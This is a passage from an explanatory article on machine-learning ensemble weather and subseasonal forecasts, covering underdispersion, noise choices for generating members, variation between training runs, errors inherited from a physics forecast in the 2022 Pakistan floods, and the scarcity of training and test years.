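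Suppose an ensemble has only 70% of the right spread, as Fahad and Singh's ensemble does for temperature, and is otherwise sound. If the distributions are normal, an event with a true chance of 2% would get a forecast probability of about 0.2%, regardless of the number of members. Out of 1,000 members, about two would show the event instead of 20.

How a model generates its members can matter as much as how many there are. Fahad and Singh normally start each member from noise that partly follows past weather patterns. In a separate experiment with 90-member ensembles, they trained five versions of the network with this patterned noise and five with plain noise. For precipitation, the average improvement over the physics ensemble was 28% with patterned noise and 18% with plain noise. In their main test, going from four to 90 members made about as large a difference.

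Repeating the training can change the result substantially. The version used for the main test improved the temperature CRPS by 34%, but the five versions trained with the same design improved it by 43% on average. Drawing more members from one trained network does not reduce this kind of error, but combining several trained networks can if their errors differ.

A generated ensemble can also inherit errors from the forecast it is generated from. For the floods in Pakistan in August 2022, the physics ensemble put the heaviest rain southeast of where it fell. All 90 members generated from that forecast depended on the same misplaced signal, and the larger ensemble did not show an increased chance of heavy rain over the Indus basin in weeks 3 and 4. FuXi-S2S predicted the unusual rainfall earlier than ECMWF's model did, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*.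 In this case, using a different model helped when adding members had not, though one flood is not enough to show which model is better in general.

Developers have only a few decades of good observations to learn such patterns from. Fahad and Singh had 21 years of physics-based forecasts for training, or about 1,100 start dates. These dates cover many storms but only a few separate El Niño events.

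Developers cannot train a network on the years they withhold for testing, so testing reduces an already scarce supply of training data. ECMWF, by contrast, can run IFS reforecasts for the past 20 years without retraining a network. Schloer and colleagues withheld five years, which contained only four major breakdowns of the northern polar vortex. An event with a 2% chance each week would occur about five times at one place in those five years. The withheld years also lie between years used for training, so the network could have learned about the climate before and after them. Hou and Wang tested VistaCast on a single year, 2022, which makes it even harder to judge how the model handles slow influences such as El Niño.

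Training several versions with different years withheld would allow a longer test, though each version would be a slightly different model. Another option is to compare the learned distribution with that of a physics model. In the winter reforecasts for 2007–2011, AIFS-SUBS members produced 112 polar vortex breakdowns between days 10 and 36, and IFS members produced 98. About half of the breakdowns in each model had a strong effect on surface weather. These simulated breakdowns are a much larger sample than the four observed events, but comparing the models would not reveal an error that both share.
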